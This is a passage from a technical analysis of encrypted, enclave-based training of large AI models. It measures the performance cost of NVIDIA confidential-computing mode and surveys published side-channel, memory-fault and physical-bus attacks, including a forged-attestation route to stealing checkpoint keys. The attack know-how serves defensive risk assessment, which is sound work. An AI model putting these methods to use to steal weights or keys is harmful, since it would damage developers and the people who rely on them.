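Lee and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, studied data-parallel training in which every GPU held a full copy of the model and the GPUs combined their gradients using a ring all-reduce. NVIDIA had not released drivers for encrypted training on several GPUs, so the researchers wrote their own GPU code to encrypt, decrypt and authenticate every transfer.

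In a ring all-reduce, each of the n GPUs cuts its gradients into n pieces. In the first half, every GPU passes a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After n−1 steps, each GPU holds the complete sum of one piece. The GPUs then need another n−1 steps to pass the finished sums around, which makes 2(n−1) steps in total. In every step, a GPU encrypts the piece it sends and decrypts the piece it receives, so each GPU performs 4(n−1) of these operations per all-reduce.

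PyTorch, the training software in the study, does not wait for the whole gradient. It collects gradients in buckets and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full, so that the exchange overlaps with the rest of the backward pass. With k buckets, the count per GPU becomes:

operations per training step = 4k(n − 1)

GPT-2-XL filled 142 buckets, which on four GPUs gives 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations per step. The image classifier ResNet-50 filled five buckets and needed only 60 operations, and it slowed down by a factor of 3.29.

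On eight GPUs, the number of operations for GPT-2-XL rose to 3,976, and the slowdown reached 81.8-fold. Each GPU sent only about 17 percent more data with eight GPUs than with four, because the pieces were smaller. The time therefore depended mainly on the number of operations rather than the number of bytes.

Larger buckets should help, and they did. Lee and colleagues varied the bucket size for GPT-2-XL on two GPUs:

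| Size of each exchange | Exchanges per step | Relative cost of each | Total relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 MB (default) | 145 | 1 | 145 |
| 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
| 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
| 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
| 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

With the best setting, training took 1.62 times as long as normal on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four. The setting clearly reduces the slowdown, but the exact amount is uncertain because the reported figures are inconsistent. Nine exchanges of 430 MB total less than 4 GB, while every other row in the table totals about 6 GB or more. The study also reports a 7.31-fold improvement on four GPUs, which would reduce a 41.6-fold slowdown to 5.7-fold, not 3.03-fold.

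### Why the emulation probably overstates the loss

Lee and colleagues ran their encryption code on the GPU's general-purpose cores, which are much less suited to encryption than dedicated circuits. AES-GCM is particularly hard to run efficiently on these cores because each step in computing the authentication tag depends on the one before. They split the computation into parallel chains to speed it up, but they could not know how fast NVIDIA's hardware would be.

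In a check of the code against a real H100 in CC mode, training times differed by 1.3 percent on average for language models and by up to 16 percent for image models. But the check used a single GPU, so it covered only traffic with the CPU. It provides little evidence about encrypting the gradients that GPUs exchange, which caused nearly all of the slowdown.

The workload probably matters even more. With the GPT-2 models, memory limits restricted each GPU to one example per step, after which it exchanged up to 6 GB of gradients. The size of that exchange depends on the model, not on how much text the GPU has processed. A developer would normally process far more text between exchanges, so the same encryption time would be spread over much more computation.

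A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to current practice. When two GPUs divided the weights and optimizer state between them, training GPT-2-XL took only 21 percent longer with encryption. This method needed five exchanges per step instead of 142. The encryption was still emulated, but the result suggests that the fortyfold slowdown came from one inefficient way of training rather than from enclaves in general.

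### Eight GPUs with encryption in hardware

Asad and Grunseid used NVIDIA's own encryption and compared the same server with CC mode and the confidential virtual machine on and off. They trained a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and a mixture-of-experts model. They tested the dense model in 16-bit (bf16) and 8-bit (FP8) number formats.

| Model | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Extra time |
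|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, dense, bf16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, dense, FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

These results are a much better guide to current hardware than the emulation, although the researchers measured only one server and did not test its security. Their company, Confidential, says on GitHub that it runs inference, training and agents in enclaves, which gives them a commercial reason to prefer low figures. However, they also published the 24 percent loss and some much worse results for inference.

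In this test, FP8 training was slightly slower than bf16 even without protection, although FP8 is normally expected to be faster. With protection on, it was 14 percent slower. A developer with a similar setup would have no reason to use FP8.

### Where the time goes

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown in training to encrypted NVLink traffic. In a separate test on four GPUs, encryption slowed an all-reduce from 185 to 156 GB/s and an all-to-all, the exchange that sends tokens to experts, from 149 to 130 GB/s. The paper lists both losses as 10 percent, but the speeds it reports give losses of 16 and 13 percent. At those speeds, an all-reduce would take 19 percent longer with encryption.

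Slower all-reduces probably explain much of the slowdown in bf16, though perhaps not all of it. To add 13 percent to a step on their own, they would have to take up about 70 percent of the step without overlapping any computation.

Slower all-reduces can't fully explain the 24 percent slowdown with FP8, because even a step that consisted entirely of all-reduces would slow down by only 19 percent. Asad and Grunseid argue that communication takes a larger share of a shorter FP8 step, but their FP8 step was not shorter. Fixed delays are a more likely explanation. Encryption increases the time for a small write from one GPU to another from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds, and FP8 training adds small computations and exchanges because it has to track the range of its numbers and rescale them.

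Starting a computation also involves a fixed delay. The processor directs the GPU by launching kernels, which are small programs that each do one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. In CC mode, each launch command goes through an encrypted channel and takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, an increase of about 12 microseconds. With eight GPUs in one virtual machine, the delay rose to about 31 microseconds.

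The processor can usually queue launches while the GPU is still busy, so this delay adds time only when kernels are too short to hide it. If none of the delay were hidden, about 60,000 launches at 31 microseconds each would account for the entire 1.85 seconds that the bf16 model lost per step, and a large model may well need that many launches per step.

Programmers can avoid most of these delays with CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of kernels and submit it as a single command. In Asad and Grunseid's simulation of a model generating text, graphs reduced the slowdown from 2.41-fold to 1.04-fold. Training repeats the same operations at every step, so graphs should help there too.

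The path between the processor and the GPU is slow, at about 10 GB/s in Asad and Grunseid's tests. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured 11 to 12 GB/s with protection and 55 to 57 GB/s without it in inference tests on a B300, a later Blackwell GPU. The slow path matters less for ordinary training because text takes up little space. At four bytes per token, 280,000 tokens take up about 1 MB, which crosses in roughly a tenth of a millisecond.

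The path becomes a problem if the software keeps part of its working data in main memory, as Kimi K2's did with activations. Moving 10 GB out of a GPU and back would take about 2 seconds instead of 0.4. Yin and Wang also found that copies that normally run in the background make the program wait until they finish. Training software that relies on such copies would need to move them to a separate thread.

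CC mode barely slows arithmetic inside the GPU. In Yin and Wang's tests, a B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8 percent of its normal speed with CC mode on.

### Why inference results look better

Asad and Grunseid report a headline loss of 1 to 3 percent for inference, well below any of their training results. Results from other inference tests vary widely. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, lost 4 to 8 percent on one H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, reported gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent for two models, calculated relative to the slower speed. Relative to normal throughput, the losses are 15 and 17 percent.

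| Inference test | Hardware | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Four or eight B200s | 1.5–3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | 1–7.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15–17% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 1–28% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% |

The lowest overhead figures depend on how a model generates text. It produces one token at a time for each user, and the GPUs spend much of that time reading weights from their own memory. They exchange little data for each token, and the delay that protection adds to these exchanges mostly overlaps with the memory reads.

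Training processes whole passages at once, as a chatbot does when it reads a prompt, so each exchange is much larger. In Asad and Grunseid's inference tests with 1,024-token prompts, the performance loss from protection was 14.4 percent when the answers were 256 tokens long, but only 1.1 percent when they were 2,048 tokens long. Reading the prompt is a larger part of the work when answers are short, and the 14.4 percent loss is close to the losses in training. Training also has a backward pass with its own exchanges.

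Tests on one GPU don't cover NVLink. Chrapek and colleagues point out that training, unlike inference, moves a lot of data between the CPU and the GPU.

The best inference results also depend on software changes that training programs may lack. Most of the 34 to 39 percent loss came from a single background copy that CC mode forced the program to wait for. After programmers moved the copy to a separate thread and made some smaller changes, the loss on one GPU fell below 1 percent. Yin and Wang found that a scheduling option that speeds up ordinary inference slowed it down in CC mode on the B300. Similar problems are likely in training software, and developers could probably recover some of the loss by fixing them. They can do less about the speed of encrypted NVLink, which depends on the hardware.

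### Saving and loading checkpoints

A trillion-parameter model has a checkpoint of about 14 TB. If 1,024 GPUs save equal shares, each GPU sends 13.7 GB to main memory.

| Speed per GPU | Where the speed comes from | Time for 13.7 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 57 GB/s | Yin and Wang, CC mode off | 0.2 s |
| 40 GB/s | Yin and Wang, CC mode on, several processes per GPU | 0.3 s |
| 10 GB/s | Asad and Grunseid, CC mode on | 1.4 s |
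| 3.5 GB/s | Asad and Grunseid, a slower measurement toward the GPU | 3.9 s |

Even the slowest case is tolerable. A developer that saved a checkpoint every ten minutes and stopped training during the copy would lose about 0.2 percent of its training time at 10 GB/s, and 0.7 percent at 3.5 GB/s. The copy would take proportionally longer with fewer GPUs, reaching 5 to 16 seconds with 256.

The training software must then encrypt the checkpoint again for storage, about 109 GB for each server with eight GPUs. At 13.9 GB/s per processor core, eight cores could finish in about a second while the GPUs continue training.

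Loading could take longer if the software is poorly suited to CC mode. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a model of 59 GiB (about 63 GB) into one GPU with the standard loader, and 8.4 seconds with a loader that opened several encrypted channels in advance. At the standard loader's speed, a GPU would take about a minute to load 13.7 GB, so loading after eight restarts a day would take around eight minutes, or 0.6 percent of the day. Attestation and starting each virtual machine would add more time, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure either.

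### Working without the usual tools

CC mode disables many of the tools that engineers use to diagnose slow jobs. In its operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) describes the GPU's event timers as inaccurate and advises against using them. The guide also lists Nsight Systems, which shows what a program is doing over time, as blocked. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* rules out profiling, the detailed measurement of individual kernels, in any confidential computing mode.

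Precise timings, like the performance counters, could become a side channel that reveals what a program is computing, but withholding them from attackers also withholds them from the developer. Asad and Grunseid found that the event timers could return negative durations.

Inaccurate timers can also make a program slower without causing an error. Some software times several versions of a kernel at start-up and keeps the fastest. If the timings are wrong, it may use a slow version for the whole run. Programmers have solved this for inference by reading a different clock on the GPU. Training software that chooses kernels this way would need the same change.

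In a large training job, one slow GPU can hold up thousands of others because they all wait for it in collective operations. Engineers would have to find it from the CPU side, using the total time of each step and messages from the training program. The cause can be hard to identify. Asad and Grunseid at first measured a 16 percent performance loss on a task where the true loss was about 2 percent, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. Restarting the machine fixed the problem.

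A developer can do most of its tuning before the real run, using a model of the same size with random weights, which are not worth stealing. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA's development mode keeps the encryption on, so it should be useful for this tuning, although the blanket restriction in *Known Issues* leaves some doubt about which tools work with it. A fault that first appears weeks into the real run would still be hard to diagnose, because switching to development mode would make attestation fail and moving the job to ordinary machines would expose the weights.

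### The price of a large run

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for its released models. If cost rises in proportion to training time, a slowdown of 10 to 13 percent would add $50 million to $65 million. A 100-day run would also finish 10 to 13 days late, unless the developer rented 10 to 13 percent more GPUs.

This is a large sum, but small compared with the growth in training costs. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis of 45 leading models that the cost of a final run had grown 2.4-fold per year. At that rate, costs rise by 10 to 13 percent every six or seven weeks. By July 2026, the most expensive single runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a chart by Poleg based on Epoch AI's data.

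The developer can limit the bill by protecting only the runs that produce valuable weights. Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion in research computing in 2024. Running all of that research in enclaves would have added $500 million to $650 million at the same rate, much of it to protect experiments whose weights weren't worth stealing.

Traffic between servers could slow training considerably more, but no published test has measured its effect in CC mode. The earlier estimate for a 41-billion-parameter model was an extra 1.6 to 3.6 seconds per step if the software hid none of the delay. Adding the 1.85 seconds that Asad and Grunseid measured inside one server, training would slow by 25 to 39 percent. For training that would otherwise cost $500 million, that would add roughly $125 million to $195 million.

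Whether the enclave is worth the money depends on the damage a theft would do and how much the enclave lowers the risk. If a theft would cost the developer $500 million, spending $50 million to $65 million makes financial sense only if the enclave lowers the chance of theft by at least 10 to 13 percentage points. If a theft would cost $5 billion, a reduction of 1 to 1.3 points is enough.

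## Attacks by software that controls the host

How much an enclave reduces the risk of theft depends on what an attacker can still do after the developer turns it on. This section assumes an attacker who controls all the software on the host but does not physically tamper with the hardware. The attacker could be one of the operator's administrators or an intruder who has taken over the operator's systems.

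### What the GPU traffic gives away

Everything that passes between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU crosses memory that an attacker controlling the host can read. Gu and colleagues traced six routes on an H100 and looked for anything a hostile host could see or change.

| Route | What the host can see | What the host might change |
|---|---|---|
| Management commands | Message headers and queue positions | Which commands the GPU receives, and in what order |
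| The driver's small memory transfers | Rough size, from the time they take | Nothing found |
| Reports of memory faults | When a fault occurs | Nothing found |
| Moving memory pages between processor and GPU | Some queue pointers and completion signals | Pointers to commands, though signatures should block forged commands |
| Orders to erase memory | The orders themselves | The signal that erasing has finished |
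| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown | Unknown |

The management commands leak the most information. The driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves its header in plaintext, including the number of queue slots the message fills. When a message fills more than one slot, the host can use that number to identify the type of command with high accuracy. The host can also change the markers that indicate which message comes next, so the GPU might skip or repeat a command. Gu and colleagues list this as a possible manipulation but do not report carrying it out.

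The timing leak is smaller. In 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU's management processor, those of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The driver uses these transfers for routine management, so their size reveals little about the model.

The security processor that erases memory sends its completion signals in plaintext because it can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it. A host that forged one of these signals might cause the driver to reuse memory before the GPU had cleared it. The leftover data would still be inside the protected region, where the host cannot read it.

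Encryption does not hide the volume of traffic, and for a training job the host can probably learn more from that volume than from any of these headers. A training step needs perhaps a megabyte of text, whereas saving a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model sends 13.7 GB out of each of 1,024 GPUs, so the host can easily tell when this happens.

The traffic between servers can reveal the model's size. In the earlier estimate for a 41-billion-parameter model, each GPU sent about 20 GB per all-reduce. An observer who recognized the pattern would halve that to get 10 GB of gradients, divide by two bytes to get 5 billion parameters, and multiply by eight GPUs to get 40 billion. The timing of the smaller exchanges might also suggest how the developer split the layers. Padding the messages would hide some of this, but it would slow links that are already a bottleneck.

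These facts would be useful to a rival, but they fall far short of revealing the weights. The operator can also make a fair estimate of the total computation from how many GPUs the developer rented and for how long. Gu and colleagues recovered no weights. They cite older studies that reconstructed models from unencrypted memory and PCIe traffic, but CC mode makes such reconstruction much harder. The main gap in their evidence is still the closed CUDA route, which carries the weights.

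Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team and recommended encrypting the headers and evening out the transfer times. NVIDIA does not appear to have replied publicly. Its newer drivers create a separate encryption key for memory-erase commands but do not use it yet. Gu and colleagues guess that NVIDIA may eventually use the key to encrypt those commands.

### Breaking into the virtual machine

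The confidential virtual machine is a more rewarding target because whoever controls it can also get the weights from the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of security flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four in Intel's TDX, published between 2022 and 2026.

Heckler (2024) abuses interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause and handle an event. The hypervisor normally delivers these signals to a virtual machine. By sending them at chosen moments, the researchers changed values inside the protected machine and bypassed authentication in OpenSSH and sudo, two standard Linux tools for logging in and gaining administrator rights. They did not try to steal weights, but an intruder with those rights inside a training machine could copy them. Linux developers have since changed the kernel to block the attack. The developer chooses the kernel and can check it through attestation, so this fix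 does not depend on the operator.

#### Single-stepping

A hypervisor can also single-step a virtual machine, interrupting it after nearly every instruction and measuring what happened in between. TDXdown, a 2024 attack listed by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, did this to Intel's TDX and counted the instructions. Intel updated its software in response, but in 2025 another group published new single-stepping techniques against TDX.

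Single-stepping reveals the path a program takes but not the data in its memory. The clearest results for AI models come from SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting single programs, and all concern inference. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) timed the individual instructions of neural networks and recovered their architecture (the number, types and settings of the layers) with 94 to 97 percent accuracy, depending on the software library, but did not recover their weights. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered weights from SGX with an average error below 1 percent, but only for the first layer of a small network.

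Both attacks worked because the CPU was running the network. In GPU training, the CPU mostly prepares text and launches kernels. Single-stepping the virtual machine might therefore reveal the sequence of launches, and with it much of the architecture, but the arithmetic on the weights runs on the GPU, where the hypervisor cannot interrupt it one instruction at a time.

The training text may be easier to get than the weights. According to Unmitigated Risk, TDXRay (2026) reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a TDX virtual machine by monitoring how the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, used the processor's cache. A training job that tokenizes its text inside the virtual machine could leak that text in the same way. A developer can avoid this by tokenizing the text on its own machines before uploading it.

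Developers should not count on chip makers to close every leak of this kind. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists side-channel and timing attacks among those that SEV-SNP does not cover.

#### Weights from ciphertext

HyperTheft comes closer to stealing a model by exploiting AMD's deterministic memory encryption, in which the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The host cannot decrypt the memory, but it can see whether a write changed the stored value. A neural network writes to the same addresses repeatedly as it runs, so the host can record a long sequence of matches and changes that depends partly on the weights.

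In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to turn such a record into weights for a substitute model. The attacker must know the victim model's input type and whether it sorts inputs into classes or predicts a number, but does not need to query it. They generated more than 8,000 sets of weights this way, and the substitutes reached 77 to 97 percent accuracy on the victims' tasks.

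The substitutes do a similar job to the victim models but have different weights. The victims were much smaller than a foundation model and were running inference. For a victim with k classes, the method records at least k runs and builds k substitutes, one for each class. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so the method would need many thousands of substitutes to reproduce the choice of just one token.

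A more basic obstacle is that, in a training job with CC mode on, the GPU does the matrix arithmetic in its own memory, where the host cannot read even ciphertext. The leak would matter mainly if the training software kept part of the optimizer's data in main memory. Even then, nearly all of that data changes at every step, so the host would learn mostly that it had changed.

AMD has largely closed this leak. Park and colleagues write that a microcode patch can mitigate the underlying attack. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, current processors can remove the leak entirely with a feature called ciphertext hiding. The leak remains on older processors and wherever the feature is off, so a developer that rents AMD machines should check that the operator has enabled it.

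#### Forged microcode

Microcode is the built-in code that tells a processor how to carry out instructions. AMD's processors accept only signed microcode updates, but in February 2025 Google disclosed that the processors checked the signatures with an insecure hash function. According to Unmitigated Risk, someone who controlled the host could therefore load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP.

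A flaw that lets an attacker rewrite the processor's behavior is more dangerous than a side channel, because the virtual machine's isolation depends on the processor behaving as AMD designed it. Google's disclosure did not involve weights, but an attacker who exploited the flaw might well be able to reach them. AMD released updates that fix the signature check. The operator has to install them, and the developer has to reject machines that still report an older version.

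StackWarp, a flaw published in January 2026, affects AMD's Zen processors from the first generation to the fifth. It lets the host change the stack pointer, which a program uses to keep track of its temporary data and where to return after each function.

If new studies keep appearing at the rate of the 12 that Gu and colleagues cite, there is about an even chance that one will be published during a 100-day training run. Their list is incomplete, so the real chance is probably higher. Installing a fix usually disrupts training little, since the job can resume from a checkpoint. The greater danger is a flaw that an attacker finds first and keeps secret.

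### Faults and side channels in the GPU

Researchers have also attacked GPU memory. Repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighboring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported eight flipped bits on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card, and none on an A100, a data-center GPU with high-bandwidth memory.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, including the A6000. NVIDIA recommends defending against such attacks with error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits, but some of the flips occurred in groups of two or three. With error correction on, the attack still caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour. Lin and colleagues also used the flips to gain administrator rights on the host computer. They reported the attack to NVIDIA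 and three large cloud companies in April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep the work secret until August 25, when it planned to publish a security notice.

None of this threatens a training cluster directly. The four cards belong to the Ampere generation, which came before CC mode, and the attack caused no bit flips on the GPUs with high-bandwidth memory that Lin and colleagues tested. The attacker also has to run a program on the target GPU. In CC mode, the host would have to break into the virtual machine to do that, and it could then copy the weights without using the attack.

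Memory faults remain a concern because, as *CloakLM* (2026) points out, only access control protects the weights in GPU memory. Lin and colleagues flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory and help control which memory it can access. If someone found a way to cause such faults from outside the virtual machine, that control might fail.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, showed that a customer with one GPU can learn about a job on another GPU on the same server by timing its own reads from main memory. Those reads slow down when the other GPU writes to many different memory pages. The researchers used the length of the slowdowns to estimate how long a language model's answers were, with a rank correlation of 0.99 (1 would be a perfect match in order).

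Song and colleagues tested inference and did not report results with CC mode on. Some of the effect should remain with it on, because CC mode also routes the GPU's traffic through main memory. The effect might be weaker if the driver keeps reusing a small staging buffer, since the signal depends on the number of different pages and levels off at around 24 MiB. In training, a neighbor might detect checkpoints, which the host can see anyway, but a customer who rents whole servers has no neighbors on them.

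If a program on the victim's side cooperates, the same channel can carry a deliberate message at 20 bits per second. Sending 2 TB of weights would take about 25,000 years, but sending a 256-bit checkpoint key would take 13 seconds. An operator that already stores the encrypted checkpoints would need only the key to decrypt the weights.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly shown a side channel or memory fault that recovers weights from a GPU in CC mode. But few researchers have tried, and most published attacks on NVIDIA GPUs assume that the attacker can run programs on the victim's GPU.

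### Stopping the job

An attacker who cannot read the weights can still stop the training. Neither NVIDIA nor AMD claims that its design prevents denial of service. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that software cannot block such attacks, for example when a hypervisor cuts off the network or the GPU's power, though cutting the power would not expose the weights.

Large training runs are unusually easy to disrupt, because one missing server can halt thousands of GPUs. Lin and colleagues cite recovery times of up to 20 minutes for a failed GPU in the cloud. If the job saves a checkpoint every ten minutes, each crash also loses about five minutes of work on average. An attacker who crashed one server every hour, with each recovery taking 20 minutes, would leave the job only 35 minutes of progress per hour, and a 100-day run would take about 170 days. Spare servers would shorten the delays,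 but the attacker could crash those too.

A subtler attacker could slow the job down instead. The hypervisor controls when a virtual machine gets processor time and how fast it can send data, so the attacker could use it to slow one server and make all the others wait. A 5 percent slowdown on one server could add five days to a 100-day run, or about $25 million if the run costs $500 million. The developer might mistake the slowdown for an ordinary hardware fault and, without the usual diagnostic tools, never identify the cause.

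The operator also stores the checkpoints, and it can delete them or refuse to hand them over. Encryption does not prevent this, so a developer needs copies elsewhere. A 10-gigabit connection could send a 14 TB checkpoint to another company's storage in just over three hours. A developer that made one such copy a day could lose about a day of training, plus the time it took to find another cluster of the same size, which could be months.

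Contracts and reputation protect better against denial of service than against theft, because the developer notices when its job stops. A commercial operator has little to gain from sabotaging a customer that pays by the hour. A government that wanted to delay a foreign developer might accept the consequences, and an enclave would not prevent the sabotage.

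## Attacks by someone with physical access to the server

A developer that wants protection from the server's operator cannot ignore attackers who open the server, because the operator's own technicians handle the machines. Many other customers can, because they mainly fear remote hackers. In September and October 2025, university researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that break processor enclaves with a small device placed between the processor and its memory modules.

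### Why the same ciphertext keeps coming back

Memory encryption works well against a thief who pulls out a memory module and reads it once, but less well against someone who can keep watching the memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the same content at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. The HyperTheft attack exploits this weakness on AMD processors, and Intel's server processors share it.

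Suppose a program keeps one secret letter at a fixed address and writes to it four times.

| Write | Letter | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext if a counter changed with every write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 7Q | 7Q |
| 2 | B | X2 | M4 |
| 3 | A | 7Q | ZK |
| 4 | A | 7Q | 3P |

An observer who watches the deterministic ciphertext learns that writes 1, 3 and 4 were the same. If the observer also knows that the program always starts with A, they can work out that 7Q means A at that address. They can build a dictionary this way without learning the key. With a counter, the observer learns nothing from the ciphertexts about which letters repeat.

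Deterministic encryption also leaves the memory open to replay. After write 2, an attacker who could put 7Q back would make the processor read A, although the program had stored B, because the processor keeps no record of which ciphertext is the latest.

A dictionary that matches ciphertexts to known plaintexts is of little use for reading weights. Intel (2026) explains that its processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks and that each block needs its own dictionary. A block holds eight 16-bit weights, and the same eight should rarely occur twice. Cryptographic programs are easier targets because they reuse a small set of values, so the attacks mostly steal keys.

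### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Method | Redirects memory addresses | Listens | Listens |
| Enclaves attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cost of the device | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |

Battering RAM is the only one of the three that changes what the processor reads. Its predecessor, BadRAM (2024), made two addresses point to the same memory, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, AMD's firmware now checks for such duplicates when the server starts and reports in attestation that it has done so. The Battering RAM device behaves normally during start-up and begins redirecting addresses later. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this lets an attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory.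 KU Leuven, whose researchers built the device with colleagues in Birmingham, says it needs only limited access to the motherboard.

The WireTap attack is passive, but its result is closer to what a developer should fear. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue used it to extract an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at a blockchain company. They then joined a blockchain's test network with a forged attestation and received the network's secret seed.

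TEE.fail matters most for training because TDX servers use DDR5 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used second-hand equipment to attack fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. That price would hardly have stopped a state or a rival developer, so the lower price mainly makes the attack affordable for poorer attackers.

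The attacker must also control the host's operating system to route the data they want through the memory module they are observing. An operator has both physical access and control of the operating system, but individual employees may have only one of these. For example, a technician who replaces memory modules may have no password for the host, and an administrator may never enter the building.

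The researchers went after the key that certifies an Intel processor's attestation keys. A small Intel enclave holds this key, d, and signs with an elliptic-curve scheme called ECDSA. For every signature, the enclave chooses a one-time secret k and computes two numbers, r and s. With h as the hash of the message and n as a public constant of the curve:

s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n), and therefore d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

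Anyone who learns k can calculate d. The signing program splits k into short pieces and uses each piece to pick an entry from a small table. Each entry has a recognizable ciphertext, so the order in which the entries crossed the memory bus during a single signature was enough to reveal k.

With the stolen key, Chuang and colleagues could certify their own signing keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. The processor had the latest security updates and Intel's top trust status, UpToDate, so a stricter firmware version policy would not have helped.

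AMD's attestation key is not exposed in the same way, because SEV-SNP does not keep it in main memory. But keys inside the virtual machine are exposed. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a standard encryption library, in a confidential virtual machine with ciphertext hiding turned on. Ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, but it does not stop someone connected to the memory bus.

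Estimates of how long TEE.fail takes range from three minutes, in a news report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), to about 15 minutes, in the 2026 review. The figures may cover different parts of the attack. The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

### How a forged report reaches the weights

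NVIDIA's attestation relies on the processor's enclave to show which machine a GPU report belongs to. Chuang and colleagues presented NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them run two applications, a programming notebook and a chatbot interface, outside any enclave while passing NVIDIA's checks. They did not attack a training job, but one that fetches its keys through attestation depends on the same evidence.

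Suppose a dishonest operator stores a developer's encrypted checkpoints and has extracted one Intel key. The operator uses an unprotected machine to ask the developer's key broker for the checkpoint key. It forges a processor quote that lists the approved software, signing it with the Intel key. It then gets GPU reports that include the broker's fresh challenge from genuine GPUs in CC mode on another server.

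An operator who can forge the quote can put any hash in it, so including a hash of the GPU reports no longer stops them from mixing evidence from two machines, as it normally would. They can also replace the hash of the temporary public key, so the broker encrypts the checkpoint key for a machine that the operator can read. The operator can then decrypt the whole checkpoint, including the weights, without touching the training cluster.

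The forged machine could also join a running job as a replacement server. If the broker gave it the network keys, the other servers would send it gradients and updated weights. Another replacement would not look unusual in a run that often replaces failed servers.

Unless the broker checks which processor signed the quote, the key can come from a processor outside the operator's data center. A thief could buy a server, extract its key at home and send the broker a forged quote from there. An outsider would still need a copy of the encrypted checkpoint, which the operator already has.

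Protecting Intel's signing enclave would not be enough either. In another test, Chuang and colleagues took a private key from a blockchain application's enclave without using a forged report. A device on a training server might similarly expose the temporary private key that the virtual machine uses to receive the checkpoint key.

### The GPU's own memory

None of these attacks reads GPU memory. Ordinary memory modules sit in sockets, so an attacker can insert a device between a module and its socket. The H100's memory has no such socket because it is sealed inside the GPU's package.

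Opening the GPU package to reach the unencrypted weights would be much harder, and a thief would have to do it on many GPUs to collect a large model. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated this attack. A thief has little reason to try it while a key taken from the processor's memory could unlock a whole checkpoint.

### How Intel, AMD and NVIDIA responded

CyberInsider reports that the TEE.fail researchers notified all three companies between April and August 2025 and that all three acknowledged the findings, but none promised a fix.

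Intel said the two DDR4 attacks fall outside what its memory encryption protects against, and that it would not list them in the public catalog of security flaws. It cited *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which its engineers first published in 2021, as the original statement of those limits. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel takes the same position for DDR5 and names fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors.

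Intel's April 2026 technical paper describes what customers can expect in two modes, and its account is more candid than most marketing for confidential computing. One of the modes stores a short integrity code with every 64 bytes of memory.

| What a physical attacker tries to do | Protection in the ordinary mode | Protection with integrity codes |
|---|---|---|
| Read memory | Partial | Partial |
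| Change memory | None | Partial |
| Replay old memory | None | None |

A message authentication code stored with each block of memory lets the processor detect altered ciphertext, and Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. It cannot detect replay, in which an attacker restores an old block along with its old code, because the two still match. It also does not stop TEE.fail, because that attack does not change any data.

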